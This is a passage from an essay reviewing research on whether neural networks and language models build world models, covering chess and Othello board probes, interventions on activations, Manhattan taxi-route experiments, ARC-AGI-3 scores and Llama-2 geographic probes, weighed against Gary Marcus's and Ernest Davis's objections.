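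In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) answer the separate question of whether neural networks in general can keep an exact record of a board. They trained small networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move. An answer counted as correct only if it got right all 64 squares, whose turn it was, the castling rights and the other details that define a position. The largest networks had about 40 million parameters, more than two thousand times fewer than GPT-3. They included a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, and three recurrent networks, which update a running summary as each move arrives.

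These largest networks got between 99.95% and 99.99% of positions exactly right on new human games. Walker and Lyons then tested them on games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. The rules were the same, but the positions looked nothing like those that people reach. Accuracy was between 96.60% and 99.03% on random games as long as the human ones. On full-length random games, which tend to be much longer, the best network got about 80% of positions right and one of the others got 61%.

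The drop on random games is the kind of evidence Marcus asks for. A program with an explicit board would score 100% on both kinds of game, so the networks must have relied partly on what positions in human games usually look like. The model that gave good directions around Manhattan until researchers closed some streets had the same weakness, but in a much more severe form. The chess networks still got more than 96% of positions exactly right in unfamiliar games of normal length, which is hard to explain unless they had learned a good approximation of the rules.

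These networks could certainly count the bishops at move 37 of an ordinary game. But Walker and Lyons trained them on the correct board after every move. LLMs don't get this training, so the result shows that networks can learn to track the board but doesn't show whether GPT-4o did. The conjecture was probably right about ChatGPT in 2023. It is much less certain for today's reasoning models, which can replay the game in writing before they answer, but none of these studies tests one on the bishop question. A correct answer after a written replay also wouldn't show whether the network had a record of the board before it was asked. Probes of chess-playing networks test that more directly.

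### Games without instructions

Chess is a poor test of whether a system can work out rules for itself, because the rules of chess appear throughout the training data. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability directly. Its small game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying actions and seeing what they do.

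At the launch, people could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. This was better evidence for Marcus than any illegal chess move, because LLMs with vast training data were failing to form the models of small, unfamiliar worlds that people were forming.

Eight months later, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

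The same LLM scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in the adapted one, which gives some support to Marcus's view that the software around an LLM matters a great deal. His argument about Claude Code lacks such a comparison. But the adapted set-up cannot explain the rise from under 1% to 70.3% or 79% in the standard set-up.

These results make it very hard to maintain Marcus's claim that LLMs never induce a proper model of anything. A player that solves such a game has worked out from a few observations what its actions will do, which is a world model in the predictive sense. Even if developers trained their models on many similar games in the meantime, the models still had to find the rules of each new one. The results are weaker evidence about persistent records, because the player can see the current state of the game and does not have to remember where everything is.

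Claude Fable 5.2 also appears on the Lichess-based leaderboard, where 98.2% of its first attempts at a move were legal over 11 games. At that rate, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about half of all 40-move games, even though it is shown the board. A general inability to learn rules probably does not explain these errors, because the model can learn the rules of games that nobody has explained to it. It seems more likely that Fable knows how the pieces move but does not always apply that knowledge.

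## Looking inside the networks: Othello boards and maps of cities

Researchers can't tell from a network's moves whether it keeps a record of the board, so they have tried to read one directly from its internal activity.

### Probes and interventions

When a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of unlabeled numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain the state of square E6 on a game board, a researcher runs the network on thousands of games and saves the activations of one layer after each move. An ordinary program that follows the game's rules records whether the square is black, white or empty after each move. Without changing the network, the researcher then trains a small model, called a probe, to predict the square's state from the activations, and tests it on new games. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight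 and adds up the results. A non-linear probe has an extra layer, so it can do some computing of its own.

A probe that succeeds on new games shows that the board position can be recovered from the network's activations. But the probe may have computed the position itself, using traces of the moves that even an untrained network passes along. To check for this, researchers also probe a network with random weights.

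A network may also encode information that doesn't affect its output. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Dean Hazineh, Zechen Zhang and Jeffery Chiu found that a one-layer network trained on the board game Othello encoded the board but did not use that encoding to predict moves, while deeper networks did.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the board state that the probe decodes. The researcher alters the activations until the probe decodes a different board, for example with E6 black instead of white, and then lets the network continue. If the network relies on that board state, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

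### The Othello result

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares, and a list of moves does not include the discs' current colours.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 140,000 games between human players. The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on human ones. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version only on games that did not begin with it. On games that did, this version's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the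 time.

Non-linear probes of the version trained on random games got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the network's activations to change the state of one square in each of 1,000 positions, and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Judged against the edited board, the network averaged 0.12 of these errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit to its activations. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach.

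Linear probes did badly at first, with error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg had the probe predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), this brought the error rate below 10%. Because a linear probe can compute so little, its success suggests that the network had already computed the state of the board. A failed probe, however, is weak evidence that a representation is missing, since the researcher may be looking for it in the wrong form.

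Marcus accepts the Othello result, but wrote in his 2025 essay that, as far as he knew, nobody had derived such a model anywhere else, "not in more complicated games" and not in open-ended environments.

### The same experiment in chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million human chess games, written as text and fed in one character at a time. The network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

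Linear probes identified which of 13 possible contents a square held with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% when applied to an untrained network. Karvonen also found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Of the moves the network then made, 92% were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal on that board, and most of the illegal moves used the missing piece. The edit also made the positions of other pieces less distinct.

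This refutes Marcus's claim about more complicated games. The claim about open-ended environments survives, because Karvonen's network had learned nothing but chess.

Karvonen also found a cause of bad play unrelated to losing track of the board. The network estimated the players' skill, which helps it predict their next moves. After 20 random opening moves, it won only 16.7% of its games against a weak version of Stockfish, and a probe classified nearly all games with such openings as played by weak players. When Karvonen pushed the activations towards "high skill", the win rate rose to 43.2%, so much of the original weakness apparently came from imitating weak players.

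Yuan and Søgaard extended the Othello work to seven models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3% to 6% of attempts failed, and with human games 22% to 37% did. Yuan and Søgaard also looked for a simple transformation to line up one model's activations with another's, and found similarities of roughly 70% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It seems weaker in one important respect, because they did no interventions, and two models can resemble each other without either using a board.

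### Rules of thumb and taxi rides

Othello-GPT can also be read as having many separate rules of thumb rather than a unified model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) partly supports this reading. Many of the network's individual units follow compact logical rules, and tampering with them changes the network's predictions in the expected way. But the study also found an internal model of the board, which these rules use. Ordinary chess programs also contain separate rules for each piece. The important question for Marcus's argument is whether the rules still give the right answer in unfamiliar situations.

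In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised a good test of whether a network has a coherent model of the game. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network with such a model should allow the same continuations after both. The Othello network trained on random games passed 98% of the time, and the one trained on human games essentially never did. Vafa and colleagues also replaced one move in ten with another legal move. The network trained on random games still completed 97% of its games legally, while the one trained on human games completed only 5%.

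This supports Marcus's argument, because LLMs learn mostly from what people write, which is more like the human games. However, Karvonen's chess network also learned from human games, about 120 times as many, so the Othello network may have had too few. Nobody has shown that Karvonen's network would pass Vafa's test.

The best-known part of Vafa's study is the Manhattan experiment that Quanta Magazine described, in which networks were trained on taxi directions. The researchers represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection with 91% accuracy. The "blocked streets" were detours, in which the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, 66% of rides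 were valid, and with a 10% chance, 6% were. A network trained on random wanderings did much better, with about half its rides valid even at a 75% chance. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from that network's directions, the map had impossible streets that crossed over others. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-wandering network and concluded instead that it had an accurate map and used it. They could read 99.6% of the intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the network's internal state to place the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network then made the correct final turn in at least one case.

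The network's record of the taxi's location failed. The network has to store thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their codes overlap. When the taxi has already driven a long way but is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true location weakens and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes an illegal turn that would be legal somewhere else. Removing this interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

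This result is a counterexample to Marcus's statement that these systems never induce a proper model of anything. But the network's record of the taxi's position fails in unusual circumstances, so it lacks the stability that his definition requires. Beckmann and colleagues also explain only the failures of the more robust network, not those of the one that broke down after a few detours.

These networks were all specialized, but Vafa and colleagues also gave general-purpose LLMs seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. The researchers then described the same situation with two different sets of statements and asked which further statements were possible. GPT-4 was fully consistent in only 21% of situations. The test is strict because one mismatch across five further statements counts as a failure. If the five are independent,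 GPT-4's two answers matched about 73% of the time on each (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). Even so, its answers depended on how the situation was described, which is better evidence for Marcus's argument than any single wrong answer. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the study included no reasoning models.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a world model in LLMs trained on ordinary text. They fed the names of nearly 40,000 places into Llama-2, Meta's 2023 open model, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always gives the average location. On places not used in training the probes, those for the largest version of Llama-2 scored 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New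 York City. Other probes predicted the year a historical figure died (0.84), the release date of songs, films and books (0.89), and the date of a news headline (0.75).

Gurnee and Tegmark saw a possible flaw in this. Llama-2 might store only which country each place is in, and the probe might learn where the countries are. They therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. The predictions got worse but stayed much better than chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

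The first abstract of "Language Models Represent Space and Time", as Marcus quoted it, said that LLMs learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The later version says that they "possess basic ingredients of a world model" and that further investigation is needed. The paper adds that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal world model. The revised claim is much closer to what the experiments support, and Marcus could accept most of it.

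Marcus and Davis made four objections to the original claim.

Most vividly, Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic. This is evidence mainly against the probe. They trained it to minimise squared error, so if a place's activations fit Britain and New England equally well, the best prediction is halfway between them, in the ocean. The network may have encoded the place's location vaguely without encoding it as being at sea. In *More than Correlation* (2023), Chen, Gan and colleagues showed how much the probe matters by training two on the same activations from a smaller model, GPT-Neo. The one trained on squared error produced shapeless blobs in which China and Japan overlapped. The other, trained on distances over the surface of a globe, put the countries in roughly the right places and kept them apart.

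Marcus also pointed out that researchers had extracted similar maps from simple word statistics since at least 2009, because places near each other tend to appear in the same sentences. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the older studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in the smaller models of the time, though the largest did best. Marcus is right that extracting such maps wasn't new. His objection also weakens the inference from a successful probe to a world model, because a map can be extracted from a table of word counts, which can't use it for anything. But it leaves open whether Llama-2 can use its map, and if the network does, the map still counts as one even though it was learned from word statistics.

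Davis objects that the model treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees and does not represent that the ends meet. But the line comes from the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark set up to give only a number on that scale. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested for the loop by starting the scale at a different longitude, and found a strong correlation (0.93) that suggests some models may represent longitude as a circle. Even a flat representation would not be a serious flaw, since people often use flat maps. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) likewise argues that there is no fundamental reason for a network to use one geometry rather than another.

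The remaining objection, that the model doesn't use the map, would count against the network if it were true. Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in Llama-2 that responded strongly to location or date. Changing the value of one unit changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, film or book. Switching off another made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" after phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in". These units clearly affect the model's predictions, but the model would need much less than a map to complete a phrase with the right continent.

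Chen and colleagues came closer by editing the activations for a city so that the probe's reading moved towards or away from the true location. The model got better at naming the city's country when the reading moved towards the true location and worse when it moved away. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects that they should have measured changes in the probability of each answer, not whether answers were true, because the models learned to predict text. The result also doesn't show that the model uses coordinates, because naming a country requires knowing only the rough region.

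### Turning Davis's bet into an experiment

Davis proposed a more demanding test, which is to ask the model for the distance between a city that the map puts in the Atlantic and one that it puts in the right place. He offered "very long odds" that the answer would not match the map.

Suppose two cities are really 300 km apart but 2,000 km apart on the map. If the model answers "about 2,000 km", and does so for many such pairs, Davis loses the bet. If it answers "about 300 km", he wins, but the reason is unclear. The model may have ignored its map or memorised the distance from a website, or the probe may have misread a position that the network had right.

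An intervention would avoid most of these problems. For example, city B might be 300 km west of city A, and city C 400 km north of A. Researchers would edit the activations so that A moves 300 km east, which would put it 600 km from B and √(300² + 400²) = 500 km from C. A model that computes distances from its map should give these new distances, while one that has memorised the distances should still answer 300 and 400. If the edit just damages the network, the answers should become erratic, and random edits of the same size should have similar effects. The cities should be obscure enough that their distances rarely appear in print.

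No study from 2025 or 2026 discussed here does exactly this, but three are relevant. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers changed the encoded position of an object and checked whether the model's description changed to match. For "above", it did in all 100 cases. This is good evidence that the model uses the encoded position, although an edit in the "up" direction might make the word "above" more likely without moving anything on an internal map. The distance test does not have this weakness, because one edit has to produce two different numbers.

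*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) supports a middle position. Probes recovered spatial information only moderately well (R² of at most 0.40), and interventions reliably shifted the models' answers. But the representations depended on task format, did not persist from one task to another, and were, in the study's words, "weakly integrated into decision-making". This is close to what Marcus would expect, though he would probably not call such representations world models.

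The most direct attempt to get distances from a model is a small case study in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers gave versions of Google's Gemma 4 an encoded location and had them complete a sentence stating the distance to Los Angeles airport. Most of the estimates were too high, perhaps because the training texts included Airbnb listings, which often give driving distances. For the location nearest the airport, a version that received the position as a continuous internal code gave the most accurate estimate. But the researchers supplied the locations, so the study shows at most that an LLM can turn a position into a rough distance. It doesn't test whether the model would do the same with a position it had learned by itself, which is what Davis bet against.
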